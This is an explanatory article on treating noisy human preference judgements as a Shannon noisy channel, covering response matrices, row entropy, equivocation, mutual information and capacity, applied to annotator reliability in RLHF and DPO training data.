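# Noisy human answers as response channels: the matrix model, its entropy, and its use in preference learning

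## What does it mean to treat a person's answer as the output of a noisy channel?

A response channel is a statistical model of how people answer questions about their preferences. It separates the answer that a person's preferences imply from the answer that the person gives. The two usually agree, but they can differ when someone misreads an option, clicks too fast or habitually picks the first option. The model describes how often this happens in a table of probabilities called the response matrix. Researchers have used such tables to plan sequences of questions, to measure how well people tell sounds apart, and to sort reliable from unreliable judgements in the data that train language models.

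Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of chatbot replies. The question was who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The person judging the replies marked the second as better.

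That mark is the recorded answer, written Y. The underlying answer, written Z, is the reply that best fits what this person cares about. Here Z was very likely the second reply, but nobody observes Z. The dataset contains only Y, and someone who cared a great deal about accuracy could have hit the wrong button.

### The response matrix

Suppose that a person compares two texts and leans towards the one listed first. When her preferences favour the first text, she picks it nine times in ten. When they favour the second, she still picks the first three times in ten. The numbers are invented, but they are enough to fill a response matrix:

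| Underlying answer (Z) | Recorded answer (Y): first | Recorded answer (Y): second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the upper row, if her preferences favour the first text, she records "first" with probability 0.9 and "second" with probability 0.1. In the lower row, if they favour the second text, she records "first" with probability 0.3 and "second" with probability 0.7. Every entry is conditional on the underlying answer, so the matrix doesn't specify how common each underlying answer is.

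Each row sums to one because she has to give some answer, but the columns don't have to. Here the first column sums to 1.2 because she leans towards answering "first". Even if her preferences favoured each position equally often, "first" would make up 60% of her recorded answers.

By convention, the matrix has one row for each underlying answer and one column for each recorded answer, and the entry in row z, column y is the probability of recording y when the underlying answer is z. To simulate a recorded answer Y, one draws it from the row for the underlying answer Z. Names for the matrix vary by field. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) refers to a noise channel and its transmission matrix. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a "confusion matrix" for each annotator,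 the person who supplies the judgements. Work on mislabelled training data often uses "noise transition matrix", and the mathematical term for such a matrix is row-stochastic. Some papers transpose the matrix, so it is worth checking whether the rows or the columns sum to one before copying a formula.

### Where the idea comes from

The channel model comes from communication engineering. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) describes a transmitter that sends a symbol and a receiver that may get a different one because of noise. If the noise disturbs each symbol independently, the probabilities p_i(j) that symbol i arrives as symbol j describe the whole channel. In his simplest example one binary digit in a hundred arrives wrong, which gives the rows (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). Within a few years psychologists were applying the model to people. In the experiments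 of Garner and Hake (1951), a subject met stimuli of different intensities in random order and named a category for each. *Paradigm versus praxis*, a later examination of their method, recounts that the experimenter recorded in a confusion matrix how often each stimulus received each response. (Garner and Hake put the stimuli along the columns, the reverse of the layout above.) George Miller, who reviewed such experiments in 1956, treated the observer as a channel. Listeners never confused two or three tones, made frequent mistakes with five or more, and could at best sort pitches into about six classes without error. These psychologists had chosen the stimuli themselves, so they knew which one each response belonged to. A researcher studying preferences does not know which row of the matrix an answer belongs to, which makes the matrix harder to estimate.

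### What happens to the recorded answers

Developers now use people's judgements of a language model's output to adjust the model, a process usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu and colleagues describe the standard procedure. Developers first train the model to imitate good replies written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, which is much easier than writing an ideal reply. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. That number should be higher for the chosen reply than for the rejected one. The reward model is often a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a score. Finally, the developers adjust the original model so that its replies score well, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

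Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Call the chosen reply w and the rejected reply l. Let π be the probability that the model in training assigns to a reply, and π_ref the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to it, usually the version from the imitation stage. For each comparison DPO makes this quantity small:

−log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] )

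Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β is a positive constant that controls how closely the model stays to the reference model. The quantity falls when the chosen reply's probability, relative to the reference model, grows faster than the rejected reply's. The logarithm of π/π_ref serves as a reward.

In both methods the annotator's mark decides which reply counts as w. If she marks the wrong one, w and l are swapped, and training pushes the model towards the reply she liked less. The formulas allow for some error because they rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better reply can lose but is more likely to win the larger its lead in score. However, they have no term for a habit such as favouring the first option.

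### Three assumptions

Pallone and colleagues study a questioner who asks one user a series of questions, each offering a few options, to learn how much weight the user gives to each of the options' features. They state three conditions under which a fixed response matrix correctly describes the user's answers.

The first is that the underlying answer Z is a fixed function of the question and the preferences. Suppose a traveller is choosing between a £30 train ticket for a two-hour journey and a £20 ticket for a three-hour one. If she values an hour at £15, the total costs are £60 and £65, so her underlying answer is the faster train. If she values an hour at £5, the totals are £40 and £35, so her underlying answer is the slower train. The tickets and her value of time fully determine Z (a fixed rule breaks exact ties), so all the randomness comes from the step from Z to Y.

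Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that such a settled answer often does not exist, drawing on sixty years of behavioural research. In surveys, people who were asked the same political question twice, months apart, often gave answers that hardly correlated. People make different choices when a patient's odds are described as "90% survival" than when they are described as "10% mortality". People also choose A over B and then rate B higher. In such cases the respondent may be making up a preference on the spot, or may have none and answer out of politeness. On their account, it is reasonable to assume a settled answer where annotators understand the question in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort them, and a choice between a clearly better and a clearly worse reply plausibly qualifies. The South African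 example looks like one of these. The assumption is much less secure for judgements of harmfulness or political neutrality. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators in their experiments, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Inconsistency alone cannot settle the dispute, though. Suppose the person with the lean has a perfectly stable preference for the second text and answers the same question twice. If her errors are independent, her two answers will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). A stable preference behind a noisy channel can therefore produce about as much inconsistency as no preference. Framing effects are harder to explain as noise. If a change of wording reverses someone's usual choice, then either her underlying answer changed with the wording, or she errs more often than not under one of the wordings.

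Pallone and colleagues' second condition is that, given the underlying answer, the recorded answer depends on neither the person's preferences nor their earlier answers. A slip of the thumb on a phone screen nearly meets this condition, because the thumb lands on the neighbouring button about equally often whatever the person's reasons for the choice and whatever they answered a minute before.

The condition has two parts, and either can fail. Independence from the preferences means that someone who slightly favours the first text and someone who thinks the second is rubbish share a row of the matrix, and so make mistakes equally often. That is doubtful, and it is inconsistent with the Bradley–Terry model. Independence from earlier answers fails when people tire, or when they remember what they said and repeat it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes fatigue among the things that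 alter human judgements, and lists annotator drift, in which labels change over time, as a common source of error in preference data. It suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits as remedies. Shannon's general channel allows for changes of this kind, because it has an internal state that affects how the next symbol arrives and may change with every symbol sent. Modelling an annotator who is careful in the morning and careless by evening would require at least two matrices and a description of when she switches between them.

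Lastly, the rows must differ for the answers to carry information. Someone who always clicks the first button to finish a questionnaire quickly has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0). Her answers are perfectly predictable, but we learn nothing about what she likes, even from a thousand of them. We also learn nothing about the preferences of someone who tosses a coin for every question, with the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5).

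### Common shapes

A few patterns of error come up again and again. The numbers in this table are again only illustrations.

| Pattern | Rows of the response matrix |
|---|---|
| Symmetric error, three options | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |
| Proper answer or habit, three options, habit favours the middle one | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) |
| Lean towards the first of two options | (0.9, 0.1), (0.3, 0.7) |
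| Avoiding ties; answers in the order first, tie, second | (0.9, 0, 0.1), (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0.1, 0, 0.9) |

In a symmetric channel, every wrong answer is equally likely and every row has the same error rate. Pallone and colleagues motivate it with a user who has no strong opinion and picks at random in a moment of indecision. With m options and a probability α of answering properly, the diagonal entries are α + (1 − α)/m and the others are (1 − α)/m. The accuracy is higher than α because a random pick is sometimes right. In the table, α is 0.7 and a random pick among three options is right a third of the time, so the accuracy is 0.8. Pallone and colleagues consider this kind of channel reasonable for short menus, but note that an option's position in a long list may affect the response.

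The habit pattern is more general. With probability α the person answers properly, and otherwise she draws her answer from a fixed distribution v, whatever the question. Its matrix is αI + (1 − α)ev^T, where I is the identity matrix and e is a column of ones. (Pallone and colleagues print ve^T, but then the rows sum to one only if v is uniform.) The table's second line uses α = 0.6 and v = (0.25, 0.5, 0.25).

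The person who leans towards the first text fits this pattern too, with α = 0.6 and v = (0.75, 0.25). She could be reading properly six times in ten and otherwise clicking from habit, with three in four of those habitual clicks on the first text. She could equally be reading every pair with care but be swayed by the order of presentation. Both explanations give the same four numbers, so the matrix shows how often each error occurs but not its cause, which matters when redesigning the questionnaire.

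The third assumption can be too weak when ties are allowed. The last line of the table describes a person who never admits to indifference. Her three rows all differ, so the assumption holds. But the middle row is the average of the other two, so her recorded answers look the same whether she is always indifferent or strongly prefers each side half the time. Requiring the matrix to be invertible is a stronger condition that rules this out, because different mixtures of underlying answers then always produce different mixtures of recorded ones. Habit matrices are invertible whenever α is above zero.

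If a questionnaire has no "tie" button, its matrix has three rows but only two columns, which is allowed because the model doesn't require a square matrix. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* treats ties as a full third category during estimation. It then removes comparisons that are probably ties from the training data, because preference training needs a winner.

### From a recorded answer to a belief

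Before asking a question, the questioner assigns a probability to each possible underlying answer. These probabilities are the prior belief, and for a single question they form the predicted answer distribution, written u. After hearing the reply, the questioner should use Bayes' rule to compute the posterior belief. To do this, the questioner multiplies each underlying answer's probability in u by the matrix entry in that answer's row and the recorded answer's column, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

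Take u = (0.5, 0.5) and the person who leans towards the first text. If she records "first", the products are 0.45 and 0.15, and the posterior belief is (0.75, 0.25). If she records "second", they are 0.05 and 0.35, and the posterior is (0.125, 0.875). "Second" is stronger evidence because she leans towards answering "first". The 0.9 in the matrix is the chance that she says "first" if she prefers the first text, while the posterior 0.75 is the chance that she prefers the first text if she says "first". These two probabilities are both 0.99 in Shannon's example, where both symbols are equally common and errors are equally likely in both directions, but in general they differ.

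The three assumptions let the questioner apply this update to the preferences themselves. Pallone and colleagues prove that an answer multiplies the probability of every set of weights that implies the same Z by the same factor. After "first" in the example, that factor is 1.5 for all weights that favour the first text and 0.5 for all the rest. Further answers multiply in the same way, but this depends on the second assumption. If she answers "first" again to the same question, the formula raises the belief from 0.75 to 0.9, but the belief should stay at 0.75 if she merely remembered her earlier click.

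Shannon entropy puts a number on how uncertain such a belief is. For probabilities p_1, …, p_n it is

H(p) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

in bits, where a term with p_i = 0 counts as zero. Shannon showed that, up to the choice of unit, no other formula meets three requirements: the measure should vary continuously with the probabilities, it should grow with the number of equally likely possibilities, and splitting a choice into two successive choices should leave the total unchanged once each part is weighted by how often it occurs. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all n are equally likely. The even prior in the example has an entropy of 1 bit. The posterior has 0.81 bits after "first" and 0.54 after "second".

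The formula for the entropy of a belief, which measures the questioner's uncertainty about Z, works for any list of probabilities that sum to one. When applied to a row of the response matrix, it measures the uncertainty about Y that would remain for someone who already knew Z.

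## What does the entropy of a row measure, and what does it miss?

The row entropy of an underlying answer is the Shannon entropy of its row in the response matrix. Pallone and colleagues collect the row entropies of a matrix P in a vector, h(P), whose entry for row z is

h(P)_z = −Σ_y P_zy log₂ P_zy

Here P_zy is the matrix entry in row z, column y, and the sum runs along the row. For the person who leans towards the first text, the two entries are

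Row "first": −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

Row "second": −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 = 0.521 + 0.360 = 0.881 bits

Her answers are harder to predict when she prefers the second text. To see what the numbers mean, suppose a friend knows that she prefers the first text in each of 1,000 comparisons and wants to store her recorded answers. Storing them one by one takes 1,000 binary digits. But about 900 of the answers are "first", so a good code mostly records where the exceptions are. By the coding theorem in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the shortest average length is about 469 digits. If she preferred the second text every time, the friend would need about 881 digits.

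### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the preference

To get one number for a whole question, one can average the row entropies, weighting each by the probability in u of its underlying answer. The result, u^T h(P), is the conditional entropy H(Y|Z). With u = (0.5, 0.5) it is

H(Y|Z) = 0.5 × 0.469 + 0.5 × 0.881 = 0.675 bits

This is how unsure someone who knows the underlying answer still is, on average, about what she will record. The questioner has the opposite problem, because the recorded answer is in hand and the underlying one is not. The doubt that remains is H(Z|Y), the average entropy of the posterior belief. The posterior entropies after "first" (60% of her answers) and "second" (40%) are 0.811 and 0.544 bits, so

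H(Z|Y) = 0.6 × 0.811 + 0.4 × 0.544 = 0.704 bits

Shannon called this quantity the equivocation. If an observer sees both what was sent and what arrived, and sends corrections to the receiver, the equivocation is the number of binary digits per symbol the observer needs to correct nearly every error. For 1,000 of these comparisons, that is about 704 digits.

H(Y|Z) and H(Z|Y) are close only because of the numbers in this example. The total uncertainty about Z and Y is the same whichever is counted first, so H(Z) + H(Y|Z) = H(Y) + H(Z|Y). Here H(Z) is 1 bit and H(Y), the entropy of a 60:40 split, is 0.971 bits, and both sums come to 1.675 bits. If the questioner instead expects her to prefer the first text nine times in ten, H(Y|Z) is 0.510 bits and H(Z|Y) is 0.345 bits. For someone who always clicks the first button, with an even prior, H(Y|Z) is 0 and H(Z|Y) is 1 bit.

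H(Z|Y) matters to a questioner who wants to learn a person's preferences. Pallone and colleagues prove that, under their three assumptions, the uncertainty left about those preferences after a noisy answer equals the uncertainty a noiseless answer would have left, plus H(Z|Y).

### Three people with the same row entropies

In each matrix below, every row gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so all six rows have an entropy of 0.469 bits. H(Y|Z) is therefore 0.469 bits whatever the questioner expects. The last two columns assume u = (0.5, 0.5).

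| Person | Rows of the response matrix | Recorded answer matches underlying answer | Doubt left about Z, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly accurate | (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) | 90% | 0.469 |
| Mostly reversed | (0.1, 0.9), (0.9, 0.1) | 10% | 0.469 |
| Answer unrelated to preference | (0.9, 0.1), (0.9, 0.1) | 50% | 1 |

The mostly reversed person may have misread the instructions and be marking the worse text. Nine in ten of her marks are wrong, but a questioner who knows her matrix loses no information from the reversal. When she records "first", the questioner can be 90% confident that she prefers the second text. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, describe the same pattern among paid annotators whose items have a correct label. They call annotators who flip labels "malicious" and point out that their labels are useful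 once someone detects and reverses the flipping.

No analysis can make the answers of the person in the bottom row informative, because the two rows of her matrix are identical and the full bit of uncertainty remains. Raykar and Yu define a spammer as an annotator whose rows are all equal. In their three-category example, every row is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and has an entropy of 1.5 bits, but a spammer who always gives the same answer has rows with zero entropy.

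Row entropy cannot separate these people because its formula adds up the same terms whichever column each probability is in. It makes no difference whether the 0.9 belongs to the right answer or the wrong one. The formula also uses only one row at a time, so the result does not depend on whether the rows differ. Row entropy therefore measures consistency, meaning how reliably a person gives the same answer when the underlying answer is the same, but not how accurate or useful their answers are.

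Asking every question twice would not separate them either. If the errors are independent, each of the three repeats her answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Swapping the order of the texts the second time would expose the person whose answer is unrelated to her preference. She would still usually click "first", so she would choose the same text only 18% of the time, compared with 82% for the other two. To tell the accurate person from the reversed one, the questioner needs outside knowledge, such as a few comparisons where the better text is beyond dispute.

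Raykar and Yu's measure compares the rows. For two options, it is (a + b − 1)², where a and b are the probabilities of a correct answer in the two rows. It is 0.64 for both the accurate and the reversed person, 0 for the person with equal rows, and 0.36 for the running example. With more options, they add the squared differences between every pair of rows and rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1.

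Screening out annotators whose answers have high entropy may not remove the bad ones. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) tested this on two datasets that still contained the people whom quality checks had flagged as spammers. In one, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language, and 19 were flagged. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 were flagged. Most of the flagged annotators looked like everyone else. The few who stood out, mainly in the harm dataset, had unusually low entropy because they gave nearly the same answer to everything.

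Fleisig and colleagues calculated the entropy of all of a person's answers, H(Y), not row entropy. But knowing Z never increases the average uncertainty about Y, so a person's average row entropy, H(Y|Z), cannot exceed H(Y). The spammers who stood out must therefore have had low row entropies too, and a filter that kept the annotators with the lowest row entropies would have kept them. Entropies estimated from few answers tend to be too low, which is a concern with only 16 questions.

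### Row entropy and error rate

The error rate of a row is the probability that the recorded answer differs from the underlying one. With two options, the error rate determines the row's entropy, but not the reverse, since error rates of 0.1 and 0.9 both give 0.469 bits. With three options, two rows can have the same error rate but different entropies. Each row below is possible for someone whose underlying answer is "first".

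| Recorded answer: first, second, third | Error rate | Row entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.922 |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.722 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.722 |

The difference comes from uncertainty about *which* wrong answer she gives. One can split her choice into two steps, as Shannon does in his third requirement for entropy. The first step, whether she errs, has an entropy of 0.722 bits. The second step, which of two equally likely wrong answers she gives, has an entropy of 1 bit but occurs only one time in five, so the total is 0.722 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.922 bits. If only one wrong answer is possible, the second step adds nothing. For a given error rate below one half, the row entropy is highest when the errors spread evenly over the wrong options and lowest when they all fall on one.

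The two lower rows have the same error rate and the same entropy, but they describe different people. Suppose the second text is a light edit of the first, and she sometimes confuses these two but never mistakes the first for the third. Her row is then (0.8, 0.2, 0), and if she records "third", the questioner can rule out "first" as her underlying answer. If the row is (0.8, 0, 0.2), the questioner can rule out "first" when she records "second". Applying Bayes' rule requires the full list of probabilities, which the error rate and entropy don't determine.

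The error rate is also an incomplete measure. Shannon warned against calculating a channel's transmission rate by subtracting the errors from the digits sent. If noise makes the received binary digits independent of those sent, about half will still be correct by chance. At 1,000 digits a second, subtracting the errors would give a rate of 500 bits a second, even though the channel transmits no information.

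The overall error rate also depends on how common each underlying answer is, as Raykar and Yu point out about accuracy. Suppose the first text is preferred in 90% of comparisons, perhaps because the designer always lists the newer model's reply first. The person who picks the first text 90% of the time, regardless of her preference, now matches her preference 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Someone who always clicks the first button matches her preference 90% of the time and has a row entropy of zero, though her answers are just as useless. The error rate is still more relevant to a developer who plans to train on the labels as they stand, since it gives the share that are wrong.

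### What makes a row unpredictable

Take the lower row of the running example, (0.3, 0.7), with its 0.881 bits. At least three quite different people could have it.

- She is inattentive. She reads carefully 40% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, so she records "second" with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.
- She is nearly indifferent. She reads every pair with care, but the second text is so slightly better by her lights that a passing thought tips her towards the first three times in ten.
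- The question is unclear. Asked which text is "better", she takes this to mean "more accurate" seven times in ten, and the second text wins. Otherwise she takes it to mean "more pleasant to read", and the first wins. (One could also say that she has a separate underlying answer for each reading.)

Attention checks might help with the inattentive person, a "tie" button with the indifferent one, and a better-worded question with the last. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts lapses of attention and unclear guidelines as noise, which researchers can generally reduce by fixing mistakes or clarifying the task. But it says researchers should keep and study disagreement that arises because a task draws on people's beliefs and experiences.

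Some evidence supports each of the three causes. For near-indifference, it comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two chatbot replies to their own past queries, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply again in 68.0% of cases overall, but the figure was 73.9% when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

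These rates give rough row entropies if we assume that the underlying answer doesn't change, both rows have the same error rate e, and the errors are independent. Two answers then agree with probability e² + (1 − e)². An agreement of 68% gives e = 0.2 and a row entropy of 0.72 bits, though e = 0.8 fits equally well and gives the same entropy. If we take the lower error rate each time, strong preferences have an error rate of 15% and a row entropy of 0.62 bits, and slight ones have 29% and 0.87 bits. These are probably overestimates if anyone switched to "about the same", since the study counts answers as agreeing only when the same reply won twice. The gap between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction, but with 29 and 46 comparisons it could be chance.

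Unclear questions are common in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined comparisons on which annotators disagreed and found that an underspecified prompt contributed to 20% of the disagreements in one dataset and 22% in another. One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a piece of database software. One reply described itself as a server in prose and the other showed a command prompt, and both are fair readings of the request. However, these are disagreements between people, and votes can split evenly even if every voter would always repeat her own answer. The percentages therefore don't measure how often one person switches between readings.

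Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone had scored an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and sorted them by likely cause. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference. In one of these, a person scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, someone gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four more looked like confusion or careless reading, and they classed the last as a real but unsettled view.

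The average gap between scores was 36.5 points where there was no real preference, 33.1 where people had built one on the spot, and 31.0 where they were confused or careless. These gaps were too similar to sort the cases by, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to look at what people were rating. The sorting is a matter of judgement, and since they chose the cases for being inconsistent, the shares are weak evidence about annotators in general. They also argue that inattention doesn't explain all the inconsistencies, because some persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

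Low row entropy can also be misleading. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer the same way every time, even if the designers had emotional support in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks cannot catch this, and suggest interviewing annotators or testing statistically whether different groups use the same item differently. Consistent annotators are also not necessarily accurate. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data on harmful prompts, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. The more consistent annotators may have been more perceptive, but someone who rates almost everything near 100 also has little room to be inconsistent.

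## How much can one noisy answer reveal?

Suppose the questioner asks the person who leans towards the first text to compare two texts, and thinks she is equally likely to prefer either. The uncertainty about Z is 1 bit before she answers and averages 0.704 bits afterwards, so her answer removes 0.296 bits on average. This expected reduction, H(Z) − H(Z|Y), is the mutual information between the underlying answer Z and the recorded answer Y, written I(Z;Y).

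The average combines two different reductions in uncertainty, 0.456 bits if she answers "second" and only 0.189 if she answers "first". An answer can even leave the questioner less certain than before. If the questioner was 90% confident that she prefers the first text and she records "second", that confidence drops to 56%, and the uncertainty about Z rises from 0.469 to 0.989 bits. But she would record "second" only 16% of the time, and the expected change over both answers is still a reduction, here 0.124 bits, because mutual information is never negative.

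### A formula that needs only u and P

Finding H(Z|Y) takes a separate posterior for every possible answer. There is a shorter route, because H(Z) + H(Y|Z) = H(Y) + H(Z|Y). Rearranging gives

I(Z;Y) = H(Z) − H(Z|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

The questioner can compute both terms on the right before asking anything. The probability of recording y is Σ_z u_z P_zy, which is the entry for y in the vector u^T P, so H(Y) is the entropy of that vector. H(Y|Z) is the average row entropy, u^T h(P). Pallone and colleagues call the difference φ:

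φ(u; P) = h(u^T P) − u^T h(P)

For the running example with u = (0.5, 0.5):

u^T P = (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = (0.6, 0.4)

h(u^T P) = 0.971 bits

u^T h(P) = 0.675 bits

φ(u; P) = 0.971 − 0.675 = 0.296 bits

Shannon described this subtraction in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* as the amount received less the part of it that is due to noise.

The first term depends on how the rows differ from one another, which row entropy does not measure. If all the rows are equal, u^T P is that same row for every u, so the two terms cancel and φ is zero. At an even split, φ is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits for both the mostly accurate person and the mostly reversed person.

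The first term can also mislead on its own. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) warns that a nearly even split in the labels doesn't make a comparison informative. In its model, a coefficient β sets how strongly the difference in reward between two replies affects the label. If β is zero and the annotator has no bias toward either label, the labels are fair coin tosses, which have the maximum entropy of 1 bit but carry no information about reward. When β is small, the information is roughly proportional to β², so halving β leaves about a quarter of it. A 50–50 split may therefore mean that the replies are equally good or that the annotators weren't paying attention.

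### Information about the preferences

The questioner usually wants to learn about Z only as a means of learning about the preferences θ, such as the value a traveller puts on an hour of her time. Pallone and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a recorded answer gives exactly as much information about θ as about Z. The proof has four steps.

1. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(θ;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|θ).
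2. By the first assumption, the preferences and the question together fix Z. Anyone who knows θ also knows Z, so H(Y|θ) = H(Y|θ,Z).
3. By the second assumption, someone who already knows Z cannot predict Y any better by learning θ as well, so H(Y|θ,Z) = H(Y|Z).
4. Substituting, I(θ;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y) = φ(u; P).

Under the second assumption, earlier answers also don't affect the noise, so the questioner can use the same P for every question and update only u. The equality holds even without the third assumption, that the rows differ, but then both sides could be zero.

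Suppose the traveller choosing between the £30 two-hour train and the £20 three-hour train values an hour at £5, £8, £12 or £15, each with probability one quarter. The uncertainty about θ is then 2 bits. She prefers the faster train if she values an hour at more than £10, so the two values of Z are equally likely. If the faster train comes first and she has the response matrix of the running example, the uncertainty about θ falls to 1.811 bits after "faster" and to 1.544 bits after "slower". The average is 1.704 bits, which is 0.296 bits lower, the same drop as for Z. At least one bit remains whatever she answers, because this question cannot separate £5 from £8 or £12 from £15.

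The equality can fail in either direction, depending on which assumption is wrong. I(θ;Y) is smaller than I(Z;Y) if her underlying answer also depends on how well she slept, because some of the information in her reply is then about her sleep. It is larger if she makes fewer mistakes when she cares more, because her reply then also gives some information about how much she cares. According to the formula, repeating a question after she has answered "first" adds another 0.239 bits, but it adds none if she just repeats her answer from memory.

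### Capacity

Since φ depends on u, the same person reveals more in reply to some questions than to others. The capacity of a response matrix is the largest value of φ over all possible u:

C(P) = max_u φ(u; P)

On average, one question can yield at most C(P) bits about the preferences, and K questions at most K × C(P). This limits how short a questionnaire can be. Identifying which of 1,000 equally likely sets of preferences a person has takes 9.97 bits. The capacity of the running example is 0.297 bits, as calculated below, so she would have to answer at least 34 questions, and probably more, since few real questions reach the best u. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) applies the same reasoning to training data. If the samples are independent and the human channel has no memory, the channel's capacity limits how much information a feedback dataset can carry about what a model is supposed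 to learn from it.

The number of possible answers also limits how much one answer can reveal, since the entropy of a recorded answer with n possible values cannot exceed log₂ n. A choice between two buttons can give at most 1 bit, the maximum that *Beyond Labels* (2026) lists for a two-way label in a study of how people classify words by sentiment. Annotators in that study also pick one word from a set and label it, so a set of four words allows eight possible answers and at most 3 bits. Noise reduces the information an answer gives, and a harder question may well bring more noise.

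Capacity means something slightly stronger in communication engineering. Shannon proved that a sender can transmit at any rate below capacity with as few errors as desired by encoding the message with suitable redundancy. A person answering questions doesn't encode a message. Her preferences determine Z, and the questioner can influence u only by choosing the question.

### Symmetric errors

Capacity is easiest to calculate for a symmetric channel, P = αI + (1 − α)(1/m)ee^T, where α is again the probability that the person answers properly rather than picking at random. Every row has the same entropy, and u^T h(P) is the same whatever u is. It remains to make h(u^T P) as large as possible. An even u does this, because it makes all m recorded answers equally likely. The capacity is therefore

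C = log₂ m − (entropy of one row)

For α = 0.7:

Two options, row (0.85, 0.15): C = 1 − 0.610 = 0.390 bits

Three options, row (0.8, 0.1, 0.1): C = 1.585 − 0.922 = 0.663 bits

On average, each answer reveals less than α log₂ m bits, which is 0.7 bits for two options and 1.109 for three, even though she answers properly 70% of the time and a proper answer is worth log₂ m bits. Pallone and colleagues explain that she would reveal the full α log₂ m if the questioner could tell which answers were proper. The questioner would then discard the random answers and take the others at face value, getting 700 bits from 1,000 two-option questions. Engineers call this an erasure channel, and lecture slides from MIT derive its capacity in the two-symbol case as one minus the share of symbols lost. When the questioner can't tell which answers are random, the same 1,000 answers are worth only 390 bits.

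Shannon's example of a channel that gets one digit in a hundred wrong shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Here α = 0.98, because the other 2% of digits are random picks and half of those are right. At 1,000 digits a second, the channel would carry 980 bits a second if a lamp marked the random digits, but without the lamp it carries 919. Shannon attributed the loss to the recipient not knowing where the errors are.

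The gap is proportionally much larger for careless people.

| α | Two options: capacity | Two options: α log₂ m | Three options: capacity | Three options: α log₂ m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| 0.9 | 0.714 | 0.9 | 1.165 | 1.426 |
| 0.7 | 0.390 | 0.7 | 0.663 | 1.109 |
| 0.4 | 0.119 | 0.4 | 0.214 | 0.634 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.158 |

Someone who answers properly one time in ten would have to answer at least 139 two-option questions to reveal a single bit.

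Shannon showed that the formula holds whenever all the rows contain the same probabilities in some order and all the columns do too, which includes some channels that are not symmetric in the sense used here. For example, the rows (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0, 0.8) describe a person who errs one time in five, always choosing the next option along. This channel's capacity is 1.585 − 0.722 = 0.863 bits, compared with 0.663 bits when the errors are split equally between the two wrong options.

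### Gallager's condition

When the rows have different entropies, an even u is not usually the best. The information theorist Robert Gallager's optimality condition tests whether a given u is. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For row P_z and the overall distribution of recorded answers u^T P, it is

D(P_z ‖ u^T P) = Σ_y P_zy log₂ ( P_zy / (u^T P)_y )

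If z is the underlying answer, this is how far her recorded answers should be expected to stand out from the average. φ(u; P) is the average of these divergences, weighted by u. The condition is that u reaches capacity if and only if

D(P_z ‖ u^T P) = C for every z with u_z > 0

D(P_z ‖ u^T P) ≤ C for every z with u_z = 0

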